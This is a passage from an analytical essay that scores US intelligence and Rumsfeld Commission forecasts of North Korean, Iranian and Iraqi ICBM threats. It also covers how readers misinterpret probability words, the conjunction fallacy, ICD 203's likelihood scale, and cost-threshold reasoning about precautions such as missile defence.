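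The commissioners warned that the United States might not know for several years that a country had decided to develop a long-range missile. If they were right, nobody outside the country can tell when five years have passed since the decision.

### What diplomacy and war changed

North Korea's 1999 pledge to suspend long-range missile tests makes both sides' forecasts harder to judge. The country flew no long-range missiles for almost half of the fifteen years that the 1995 forecast covered. The agencies had expected technical difficulties to hold it back, not a bargain over testing, so they may have been right partly by luck. Luck was probably not the main reason, because North Korea resumed its launches in 2006, and both the long-range missile it flew that year and its 2009 satellite rocket failed.

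The pledge also makes it hard to score the 1999 judgement that North Korea would probably test the Taepo Dong 2 that year. The agencies had added "unless delayed for political reasons", which is what happened, so the judgement was not wrong as worded. But they had not said how likely such a delay was.

The Commission's estimate for Iraq was never tested. The commissioners had judged that Iraq could pose an ICBM threat within ten years of the United Nations lifting its controls, but war brought down Saddam Hussein's government while the controls were still in place. In January 2002 the U.S. Intelligence Community had given almost the same figure, judging that Iraq could develop and test a missile like the Taepo Dong 2 within about ten years of deciding to do so. Yet most agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to test any ICBM able to threaten the United States before 2015, even if the controls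 ended soon.

A warning can also change what it warns about. If Washington negotiated over North Korea's tests partly because it feared the Taepo Dong 2, the commissioners may have helped delay the threat they described, and it would be unfair to count that delay against them. Still, their warning doesn't deserve credit for every missile that failed to appear, and no one can know what North Korea would have done without the 1999 talks.

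### Iran in 2025 and 2026

American officials still make conditional estimates of Iran's chances of an ICBM, much as the commissioners did. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that Iran could turn its satellite launchers into a "militarily-viable ICBM" by 2035 if it chose to. Yet in a table on the same page, the agency left out that condition and listed Iran with no ICBMs now and 60 in 2035, ten more than North Korea.

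The chart was also the work of one agency. PISM, a Polish research institute, noted that it appeared in place of a formal National Intelligence Estimate, which all the agencies would have prepared. So, unlike in 1999 and 2002, the public had no record of whether the other agencies agreed.

On 24 February 2026 President Trump told Congress that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States. Two sources told Landay and colleagues at Reuters that the agencies had not changed their 2035 assessment. Another said Iran would probably need up to eight years at the earliest to produce an operational ICBM, even with Chinese or North Korean help. Hindustan Times' *Can Iran's missiles reach the US and Europe?* cited a CNN report in which people familiar with the intelligence said there was no evidence that Iran was pursuing an ICBM to strike the United States.

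The strikes on Iran began on 28 February, and a ceasefire took effect on 8 April, according to *US intelligence shows Iran retains significant missile capabilities* (Turan, 2026). During the fighting, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, presented the agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate. The written version kept the 2025 judgement almost word for word, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*. Her spoken claim was weaker, because a country can begin to develop a missile long before it has one. She said Iran had technology it could use "to begin to develop" such a missile before 2035, according to *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026). She added that the agencies would update these assessments once they knew the full effect of the strikes.

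At the same hearing, Senator Tom Cotton, the committee's chairman, suggested that Iran could have had an ICBM able to threaten the United States in six months. According to Jewish Insider's *Iranian regime is ‘intact but largely degraded’ amid strikes* (2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe did not confirm this. He answered that Iran would gain the ability to reach the continental United States "if left unimpeded", but gave no date.

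The estimates of six months and nine years may be for different things. David Albright, a former United Nations nuclear inspector, told Landay and colleagues that Iran could already launch a very long-range missile because it had satellite launchers. But he thought it still needed a lot of work on a re-entry vehicle, the shell that would bring a nuclear warhead down intact. An estimate of the time to a first long flight will therefore be much shorter than an estimate of the time to a usable weapon. The commissioners ran into the same difficulty when they gave five years for both.

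These recent estimates cast some doubt on the commission's judgment about Iran. In 1998 its members thought Iran could demonstrate an ICBM-range missile within five years of deciding to, with foreign help. By 2026 Iran had spent another 28 years building missiles and had put satellites into orbit, yet one of Reuters' anonymous sources thought it would probably still need up to eight more years. Part of the difference must come from the later estimate's stricter standard, which was an operational weapon rather than a demonstrated missile, and part from Israeli air strikes that damaged Iran's missile factories in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is also only between two estimates. Still, if five years had been about right in 1998, one would expect a shorter estimate by now.

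The war has made the next estimate even harder. Gabbard expected a surviving hostile government to spend years rebuilding its missile forces. American officials have put Iran's remaining stock at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said such counts could be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". It is harder still to estimate whether a country will decide to build a new missile than to estimate how many it already has.

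### Scoring the claims

The 1995 forecast was easier to get right because a missile able to reach only Alaska or Hawaii would not have disproved it. This exception did not affect the result, because by the end of 2010 no new country had demonstrated a missile able to reach any of the 50 states.

| Claim | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1995: no new country will have a missile able to reach the 48 states by 2010 | None had one | Right |
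| Commission: a country with a Scud-based industry could fly an ICBM about five years after deciding to | North Korea flew one in 2017 and Iran has flown none; nobody outside knows the decision dates | Cannot be scored |
| Commission: Iraq could pose an ICBM threat within ten years of the UN lifting its controls | Saddam Hussein's government fell first | Cannot be scored |
| Commission: North Korea and Iran were already pursuing missiles to threaten American territory | North Korea later built them; Iran has not | Plausible for North Korea, unproven for Iran |
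| Commission: the United States might have little or no warning in some scenarios | None of the scenarios is known to have happened | Cannot be scored |
| 1999: North Korea will most likely pose an ICBM threat by 2015 | It reached orbit in 2012 and flew an ICBM in 2017 | Right if a satellite launcher counts, otherwise two years early |
| 1999: Iran probably will by 2015 | It tested no ICBM | Wrong |
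| 1999: Iraq possibly will by 2015 | It tested no ICBM | Cannot be scored |

The intelligence agencies made most of the forecasts that can be clearly judged right or wrong, because they gave dates and said what was likely. The commissioners avoided most definite errors by not saying how likely anything was. Their report is no worse for that, since a government may need to know what it would face if an enemy tried hard. But the lack of errors doesn't prove the commission right, because so few of its claims could have turned out wrong.

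"Right" in the first row also needs some care, because a single result cannot show whether the chance of such a missile had been 2 per cent or 20. The agencies called the chance "low" in 1993 and wrote "will not" in 1995, and both judgements fit what happened.

The same is true of the miss on Iran, since something that will "probably" happen sometimes does not. A common way to score a probability is to square its difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If "probably" meant 65 per cent, the forecast scores 0.65², or about 0.42. Some analysts in 1999 had given Iran less than an even chance of testing an ICBM by 2015. If they meant 40 per cent, they score 0.16. By 2002 one agency, which the summary does not name, did not expect the Iranian threat until after 2015, and it did better than the majority. The commissioners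 gave no probability, so they cannot be scored this way.

The agencies were more accurate about Iran when they forecast a less demanding milestone. In 2002 most of them expected Iran to take until the second half of the decade to test an "ICBM/SLV", a category that included satellite launchers (space launch vehicles). Iran first launched a satellite into orbit in 2009, so the forecast came true. But the satellite was very small, and the rocket was not a missile that could carry a warhead to the United States.

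In a January 2002 article that Frontline quotes, *How Politics Helped Redefine Threat*, Michael Dobbs of the Washington Post wrote that until 1998 the agencies had held it as "an article of faith" that no new hostile country would pose a long-range missile threat before 2010. Barely a year later, he wrote, CIA analysts were saying something entirely different. Part of that difference came from new definitions, as Cirincione had argued. The agencies' earlier view turned out to be correct on the question they had asked in 1995.

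### What the participants said later

Some supporters on both sides overstated their case. Gingrich told Frontline in 2002 that once a country could buy what it needed on the world market, the United States might face a new missile threat within "a year or two". The commissioners had been more careful, and no country is known to have bought a complete ICBM since. Eugene Habiger, a general on the other side of the debate who had commanded American strategic nuclear forces, guaranteed that hostile states would not have a working ICBM for "tens and tens of years". North Korea flew one fifteen years later. His claim that no country could develop such a missile unnoticed was better supported. He argued that the country would have to test the missile and American satellites would see the launch, and North Korea's 2017 tests were plainly visible.

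Cirincione later argued, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failure* (2002), that reports like the commission's had helped to turn the government's attention away from terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001. He compared the $8 billion a year budgeted for missile defence with the $1.7 billion allocated the year before for combating terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction. This criticism applies more to the people who used the report than to the commission, which Congress had asked only about ballistic missiles. Wolfowitz, who by then did have to set priorities, had answered that the country already had some capability against terrorists and none against long-range missiles.

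Some commissioners remained proudest of pushing the agencies to share and interpret what they knew. Blechman recalled in Scarborough (2004), an excerpt from a book about Rumsfeld, that the first briefings were "pap" and that Rumsfeld "pressed and pressed and pressed" until the members got the full story. Woolsey remembered Rumsfeld's concern that analysts would not use judgement to fill gaps in the direct evidence, and said that they had to do so.

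The excerpt offered that advice just as analysts were being criticized for assuming too much about Iraq. Three weeks earlier, Berkowitz (2004), in *Why We Didn't Get the Picture*, had described how American intelligence on Iraq "collected a little, and assumed a lot". David Kay, who had led the search for Iraq's weapons after the invasion, had just told Congress, "It turns out we were all wrong, probably." The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* explains that analysts had credited Iraq with a hidden missile force because they could not account for every missile it had once owned. They had underestimated Iraq's progress in the 1980s and were now overestimating it. Woolsey was right that analysts sometimes have to go beyond their evidence, and somebody should have considered the possibility of a third stage before the August 1998 launch. But going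 beyond the evidence also led analysts to believe in Iraqi missiles that did not exist.

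## Why do readers take "could" to mean "probably"?

Garwin thought the Rumsfeld Commission had been precise in describing what could happen rather than what was likely. In 1999, Walpole gave senators a mixture of the intelligence agencies' judgements, some about what could happen and some about what was likely. Jesse Helms summed them up as a threat from North Korea now and one from Iran within ten years. Helms had political reasons to hear it that way, but psychologists have found that people make similar mistakes about laptop batteries and football teams, and intelligence analysts have also misread one another's words.

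### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, an early National Intelligence Estimate stated that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that agreed the wording. Kent (1964) described what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a classified essay for other intelligence officers.

A few days after the estimate appeared, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

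In this case the readers took the phrase to mean lower odds than Kent did, while Helms did the opposite with "could". The phrase didn't specify any odds, so the readers supplied their own.

Kent proposed a scale that matched five expressions, from "almost certainly not" to "almost certain", with ranges of probability. He also wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it. A plain "possible" would prompt readers to make contingency plans, but he warned that they would stop responding to it if analysts kept raising trivial possibilities. The dissenting agency made a similar complaint in 1999.

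Kent listed "could" as a synonym for "possible", and noted in a footnote that analysts also used it as shorthand for a capability, as in "the Soviets could develop" a certain radar, when they had no evidence that anyone was developing it. He called the two uses close but not identical. In ordinary speech, he wrote, people often use "possible" for something fairly unlikely, with a chance below 40, 30 or 20 per cent. So a senator who reads that Iran could build an ICBM has at least three meanings to choose from: Iran has the means, there is some unknown chance that it will, or there is a small chance that it will.

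Some of Kent's colleagues thought he was giving language a false precision. Kent called them "poets", but conceded that many readers were poets too and would miss his exact meaning however carefully he wrote. An editor's note to a later edition of his essay says his attempt to quantify such judgements "did not prevail". *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion survey, found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

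### What people mean by "can"

Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, studied how speakers choose between "can" and "will". In four experiments, they showed people how much a product feature varied and asked for natural sentences about it using one word or the other. If a laptop's batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. People reserved "can" for the top of the range whether the feature was good or bad, and when they qualified it, they most often added "up to".

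In a fifth experiment, people understood "can" in such sentences to mean "possible" but still thought the outcomes were probable. Teigen and Filkuková called this a communication paradox, because speakers choose outcomes because they are extreme, and extreme outcomes are usually rare.

Later studies measured the gap. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, report that speakers used "possible" for outcomes with a 5 to 10 per cent chance, although people asked to translate the word into a number typically say about 50 per cent. In an earlier study by two of them, participants saw how often different rises in sea level occurred, and described a 45 cm rise, which had a frequency of 10 per cent, as possible. The same people then put its chance at 50 per cent, even though they had seen the figures.

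Researchers have replicated the finding about extreme outcomes with British, American and Norwegian participants, using graphs, tables and text. People who were good with numbers showed the effect as much as anyone else. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova also found the opposite pattern, in which speakers call the lowest values "certain".

The 2023 experiments narrowed the finding. In the first, 114 British residents chose both the probability word and the outcome. The researchers discarded more than a quarter of the sentences because they made no sense. Only about 15 per cent of the rest named an extreme outcome, and the majority named the most common one. The preference for extremes therefore seems specific to certain words, such as "can" and "possible". But people overestimated the chance of the outcome they had named even when it was an ordinary one.

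One possible explanation is that people take "3.5 hours" to mean "up to 3.5 hours", which would make a high probability correct. Juanchich and colleagues tested this kind of explanation and found that only a minority read predictions as upper or lower limits. Those who did gave no higher probabilities than the rest.

The earliest date by which a country could have a missile is also the extreme end of a range. In 1995 Osias and his analysts tried to set such dates so that there was only a 5 per cent chance of the country having the missile sooner. Someone who reads an earliest date the way people read "can last 3.5 hours" will take it for the expected date. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments involved missiles or senators. The cases also differ because a country builds its first ICBM only once, so the range of dates can't be measured by repeated tests, as a battery's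 life can.

Readers may be especially likely to take "could" to mean "probably" in warnings. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen ran experiments on cosmetics, drugs and other products, and found that people thought side effects that "can" occur were more frequent than the intended benefits.

People seldom mention an outcome if they think its chance is negligible, and an official who warns a Senate committee about an outcome presumably has a reason. Listeners therefore sensibly take "could" to mean more than "not strictly impossible", but they are mistaken when they infer "probably" without further evidence.

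### When a story seems likelier than its ending

The Rumsfeld Commission described how a missile threat could appear if a country hid its work, got foreign help and launched from a ship. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published evidence that this sort of detail can make an outcome seem more probable when it should make it seem less probable.

Their participants included 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events.

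Those two figures cannot both be right. Relations might break down with an invasion or without one, so:

P(suspension) = P(invasion and suspension) + P(suspension without invasion)

The last term cannot be less than zero, so the suspension must be at least as probable as the combination. Psychologists call the error of rating the combination as more probable the *conjunction fallacy*. Students made it too. They gave a 2.2 per cent chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1 per cent chance to a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

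No individual forecaster contradicted himself, though, because each saw only one version. The second group may have learned from the question that a crisis over Poland might lead to a break in relations. The first group's 0.14 per cent may have been too low because nobody in it had thought of Poland, in which case the scenario improved the forecast.

This cannot be the whole explanation, since people make the same error with both statements in front of them. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer is wrong, but 58 per cent chose it. When the researchers gave the age to a different, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have misled people more than the extra detail did.

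Adding a motive can also make an event seem more probable. Students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling by how likely they were. Only 23 per cent thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict, but this rose to 50 per cent when the statement said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. The statement with the motive cannot be more probable, because it excludes killings for any other reason. Likewise, a scenario in which North Korea builds an ICBM to keep American forces out of a war may sound more convincing than the statement that North Korea will build one, but it cannot be more probable.

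Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge the chance that both occur, and that the first figure, which is higher, then anchors their estimate of the second. A reader told that a country has a 60 per cent chance of building a missile if it tries may therefore anchor on the 60, even when the country is so unlikely to try that the overall chance of a missile is only 6 per cent.

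A longer story is also less likely to come true in full, because every step has to happen. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before, the whole sequence has only about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵), even though each step is likely. The same arithmetic applies to detailed stories about AI. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that something is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to judge how probable it is.

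### Imagining an outcome and listing its causes

Imagining an event may make it seem more likely even without a causal story. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment in which 97 students imagined, before the 1976 presidential election, that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking some students to explain the result as well made no difference, which suggests that imagining it was enough.

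However, the effect was inconsistent. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made students more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but did not change their predictions of the team's record.

In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested whether imagining an event repeatedly makes it seem more plausible. They asked 30 students to imagine meeting people they knew, in familiar places, and to rate the plausibility of each meeting from 1 to 5. Unpleasant meetings averaged 2.27 when imagined once that day and 2.77 when imagined four times. Pleasant ones rose from 2.47 to 2.81, while neutral ones hardly changed. The effect might also apply to a missile attack, an emotional subject that supporters of missile defence often described. But this was a small study of everyday encounters, and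 even after students had imagined the unpleasant meetings four times, they rated them only about as plausible as neutral ones, still below the middle of the scale.

Listing the specific ways an event could happen, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler call "unpacking" it, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. Their *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians short descriptions of patients and found that the physicians tended to discount possibilities that the question did not specify.

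By this theory, people should find "a hostile country threatens the United States with a missile by 2010" less likely than the same threat with the routes listed: the country builds an ICBM, buys one, fires a shorter-range missile from a ship, or uses some other route. The commissioners unpacked the threat in this way when they listed the routes. Unlike the forecasters in Istanbul, someone who gives the longer description a higher probability may be closer to the truth, because the list can remind him of routes he had overlooked.

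If support theory is right, describing only the ways a missile could appear makes the threat look more likely, even when every statement about it is true. Such an account leaves out the reasons the missile might not appear: the money runs out, the stages do not separate, a government falls, or diplomats negotiate a freeze on tests. Cirincione thought the 1999 analysts had neglected the last of these.

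### What a best estimate hides

Analysts could avoid this by reporting only what they think most likely, but then readers would never hear about the other possibilities. On Kent's own scale, analysts who saw a 30 per cent chance of something important would call it "improbable", and he admitted that this would probably sound much more negative than they intended. He could only advise them to use a few more words.

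The agencies' writing habits made this misreading worse. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, studied the words analysts had used to express probability in key judgements since the 1950s. The most common by far was "will", with more than 700 uses. GAO had faulted the 1995 estimate for an unqualified "will".

A reader could take "will not" to mean a chance of zero and "could" to mean a chance of 50 per cent, even when both writers meant 5 per cent. In the later experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, people rated predictions of the most likely value and of an extreme value as equally correct. They found the most likely value more useful and the extreme one more interesting, so an agency that reports only one will leave out something that readers want.

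### The rules in Directive 203

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, now has rules for this in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). When analysts express a likelihood, they must use words from a fixed scale descended from Kent's.

| ODNI's terms | Chance | Kent's nearest term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |
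| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | None | |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | None | |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

Several other rules address faults that critics had found in the missile estimates. Analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should assess plausible alternatives, especially when an improbable event would have serious consequences. They should explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones. In 1999, that would have meant telling readers how far new definitions had moved the dates. They should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong.

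Under these rules, the 1995 analysts could have written that there was "almost no chance" that North Korea would have an ICBM able to reach the 48 states by 2010, and readers could have looked up what that meant. "Could" and "possible" are not on the scale. The directive does not forbid analysts to describe a capability, so they can still write that a country could build a missile without giving odds.

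The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which is how sound analysts think the basis for their judgement is. A person can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. A guess about a secretive government's plans might also put the chance at even, but with low confidence. Analysts must not state both a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because senior readers had found such sentences confusing.

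### Does the scale work?

The scale's definitions are at least close to ordinary usage. According to research reviewed by Juanchich and colleagues, people generally take "likely" to mean about 60 to 80 per cent and "unlikely" to mean 10 to 40 per cent, and their interpretations are fairly stable over time. Readers who have never seen the directive's table should therefore understand those two words roughly as intended.

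Readers may still misunderstand estimates of quantities, such as a missile's range. In the battery experiments, people used "unlikely" for durations beyond any in the data, which had a frequency of zero. An analyst who writes that a missile is "unlikely" to fly 12,000 km may likewise mean that it can't, but the directive defines the word as a 20 to 45 per cent chance. Dhami (2018) points out that analysts rely on earlier reports from other agencies, so a misunderstanding can pass into the next assessment and errors can build up.

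The rule about confidence has worked less well, and putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences did not end the confusion. The National Intelligence University wrote an internal critique based on information up to April 2019, which the government released in 2024. It found that the directive had never defined confidence levels, that agencies applied different criteria, and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate".

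In an invented example from the critique, an analyst writes that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, and then that he has low confidence in this judgement. The directive permits the two sentences, but they make no sense together, because an analyst with such a poor basis for his judgement should not be almost certain.

### Putting odds on an "if"

Conditional estimates are harder still, because they need two likelihoods. An analyst might write that a country is "likely" to have an ICBM within five years if it decides to build one. The scale makes this a chance of 55 to 80 per cent, but only in the case where the country decides. If the analyst adds that such a decision is "unlikely", or 20 to 45 per cent, the reader can multiply:

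lowest: 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11

highest: 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36

The chance of a decision followed by a missile is between 11 and 36 per cent, or "very unlikely" to "unlikely" on the directive's scale. Few readers will calculate this, and none can if the analyst leaves out the second sentence. The directive tells analysts to state the assumptions an argument depends on, but it does not tell them to say how probable those assumptions are.

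Kent wrote that when his colleagues could not make an estimate, they sometimes gave a string of "ifs" without odds for any of them and hoped the reader would keep them in mind. They were more careful with one set of tables, which showed how a country might divide its nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. In case someone separated the tables from the written cautions, they printed across them in red that nobody should use the figures without those cautions. The Defense Intelligence Agency was less careful in 2025, when it left the condition out of its table of Iranian missiles.

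Even a careful analyst may be unable to estimate the probability of the first step, since a foreign leader may not have made up his mind. In such cases, Kent advised writing "possible" without adding how likely the event was. The reader would then know that the event deserved some planning, but would have to decide how much without knowing the odds.

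## When is a possibility enough reason to act?

How much a government should spend preparing for a merely possible event depends on what the preparations cost, how well they would work and how bad the event would be.

### The threshold

Let *p* be the chance of an event that would cause a loss *L*, and suppose a precaution costs *C* and would remove a share *r* of that loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the government pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The precaution is worth taking when

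C + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (rL)

In an invented case, a missile attack would cause a loss of $1 trillion, counting deaths as well as damage. Medical supplies and evacuation plans would cost $100 million and reduce the loss by 1 per cent, or $10 billion, so they are worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 1 per cent ($100 million divided by $10 billion). A missile defence would cost $100 billion and halve the loss, so it is worth building only if the chance is above 20 per cent ($100 billion divided by $500 billion).

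An attack described only as "possible" could have a 0.1, 5 or 50 per cent chance of happening. Neither precaution is worth its price at 0.1 per cent, only the medical supplies are at 5 per cent, and both are at 50 per cent. A senator who knows only that an attack is possible therefore can't decide whether to fund either one.

The $100 billion figure is at least a realistic order of magnitude. In its review of fiscal year 2021, GAO put American spending on missile defence since 2002 at over $174 billion, though that total included defences against shorter-range missiles.

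The *p* in the formula is the chance of the loss, which is lower than the chance that a hostile country has the missile, because the country must also fire it or gain something by threatening to. The share of the loss that the defence removes, *r*, matters just as much. If most interceptors went after decoys and the defence removed only 5 per cent of the loss, the threshold would be 100/50, or 200 per cent, so the defence would not be worth building even if an attack were certain. This is why Garwin could accept everything in the Rumsfeld Commission's report and still oppose the planned defence.

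### Warning time

A precaution also has to be ready in time. Suppose a country needs five years to build an ICBM and hides the first three years of work, and the United States needs three years to deploy a defence it has already developed:

warning = 5 − 3 = 2 years

delay = 3 − 2 = 1 year

The defence arrives a year after the missile does.

If the Clinton administration had waited for signs of a threat before starting its "3+3" plan, it would have needed six years to develop and deploy a defence. The commissioners thought a determined country could build an ICBM in about five, so the United States would have been a year late even if it had learned of the country's decision immediately. Development therefore had to start before any warning. Deploying before a warning is harder to justify, because deployment costs far more and doing it early might gain only a year.

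Some more invented figures show how much harder. Development costs $5 billion and deployment $100 billion. Once the country has its missile, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that it causes the $1 trillion loss. The defence would halve that loss, so each year of protection is worth $10 billion. The government will develop and deploy the defence if it sees a missile programme, so it only has to decide whether to pay before then, at the risk of paying for a defence it turns out not to need.

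Let *q* be the chance that the country starts such a programme. Paying early costs *C* whatever happens. Waiting costs *C* only if the programme appears, plus $10 billion for each extra year without protection. If early payment would save *n* years, it is better when

q > C / (C + 10n)

with *C* in billions of dollars.

| Warning | Years unprotected if development waits | Years unprotected if only deployment waits | Develop early if *q* is above | Deploy early if *q* is above |
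|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 0 | 33% | Never worthwhile |
| 2 years | 4 | 1 | 14% | 91% |
| None | 6 | 3 | 14% | 77% |

With two years' warning, a one-in-five chance of a missile programme justifies development but is far too low to justify deployment. If the country could hide its work completely, the case for early deployment would be stronger, but the government would still need to think a programme very likely before deploying early. A higher chance of attack or a cheaper defence would lower the probability needed to justify either step. The commission's finding about warning was therefore a good argument for the first half of "3+3", but a weaker one for deploying at once.

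The plan's timetable may have been too optimistic. GAO's June 1998 report on the programme, listed in LegiStorm's *GAO Reports by subject*, was subtitled "Even With Increased Funding Technical and Schedule Risks Are High". According to Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024), a 2019 study found that interceptors' kill vehicles, satellites and strategic systems take roughly seven years from contract to first flight. If development takes seven years instead of three, there is even more reason to start before a threat appears.

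Deployment went faster. In 2002 President Bush directed the Pentagon to field missile defences rapidly, and in 2005 GAO found the first system against ICBMs from Northeast Asia "on the verge" of activation. That was about the three years that "3+3" had allowed, but the system was not yet reliable. In 2012 GAO found that flight-test failures had forced the Missile Defense Agency to suspend or slow production of three of the four interceptors it was making. The agency has also struggled to test its defence against ICBMs. Defense News reported that by 2024 it had never carried out more than two successful intercept tests of that system's operational interceptors within any two-year period.

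### When the probability is only a range

Analysts may be able to say only that the chance of an attack is between 5 and 40 per cent. That is enough to justify the medical supplies, because the whole range is above their threshold of 1 per cent. The missile defence's threshold of 20 per cent falls inside the range, so that decision depends on where in the range the actual chance lies. AI developers face the same difficulty when they cannot rule out that a new model is dangerous.

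One answer is to average the range, because expected loss rises in proportion to *p* and so only the average matters for a single decision. Someone with no reason to favour either end could use the midpoint, 22.5 per cent, which narrowly justifies building the defence. But if the government can learn more before committing, the width of the range matters too, because a study that might lower the estimate to 5 per cent could save most of $100 billion.

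A more cautious answer is to plan for the worst. A planner can use the highest probability in the range, or ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. The worst outcome is an attack, which would bring the total cost to $600 billion with the defence, including the $100 billion spent building it, and $1 trillion without it, so maximin favours the defence. Under a milder rule, minimax regret, the planner compares the cost of each possible mistake. Building the defence and never needing it wastes $100 billion, while failing to build it and then being attacked costs $400 billion more than necessary, so this rule also favours the defence.

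The rules differ in how much they would let the government spend on a defence that halves the loss:

| Rule | Highest justified cost |
|---|---|
| Expected loss, using the midpoint of the range | $112.5 billion |
| Expected loss, using the top of the range | $200 billion |
| Minimax regret, ignoring probability | $250 billion |
| Maximin | $500 billion |

Maximin gives the same answer as the threshold formula with *p* set to 1. A planner who uses it spends as if the attack were certain, even if the chance is one in a million.

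Caution has some merit when a country could not recover from the loss. But a planner can allow for this by making *L* larger, while still considering how unlikely the event is. Worst-case rules also depend heavily on which disasters the planner thinks of. If he considers only a North Korean missile, the rule favours building a defence, but it may not if he also considers how Russia might respond.

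### Precautions with dangers of their own

The precautionary principle in environmental regulation holds, roughly, that a government should not wait for proof of harm before it acts. In its strong form, it makes whoever creates a risk prove that the activity is safe, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong form gives no guidance because regulation and inaction both create risks, so it forbids both.

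He thought the principle seemed useful only because people overlook some of the dangers. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, notice the risks that come easily to mind, and focus on how bad an outcome would be instead of how likely it is. They also tend to look at one problem at a time and miss the side effects of solving it.

Each side in the missile debate could claim to be the cautious one. Supporters of missile defence wanted protection in case a hostile country built an ICBM. Supporters of the ABM Treaty wanted to maintain its limits on missile defence in case Russia responded to an American system by keeping more nuclear weapons. When the United States left the treaty, the START II agreement to cut both countries' nuclear weapons ended too.

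Arms control also carries risks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the defences available if North Korea did build an ICBM, and North Korea's 1999 pledge to stop flight tests still allowed its engineers to develop missiles on the ground.

A side effect can be added to the formula as an expected harm *H*:

p > (C + H) / (rL)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that building the defence makes a nuclear war with Russia half a percentage point more likely, and that such a war would cost $20 trillion. Then *H* is 0.005 × $20 trillion, or $100 billion, and the threshold for building the defence rises from 20 to 40 per cent. If the defence had another benefit, such as stopping an accidental Russian launch, *H* would be smaller and might be negative.

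A nuclear war with Russia is possible with or without the defence, and it is the worst outcome either way. Maximin therefore no longer favours one option over the other, which is the paralysis that Sunstein described.

Defenders of the precautionary principle can reply that few people hold the strong version. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which Sunstein quotes, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. That wording rules out a common excuse for doing nothing without requiring every precaution. Sunstein also accepted that a small chance of disaster can justify spending money, as with terrorism, and he cited a collection of cases, including asbestos, in which governments had reacted too slowly to real risks.

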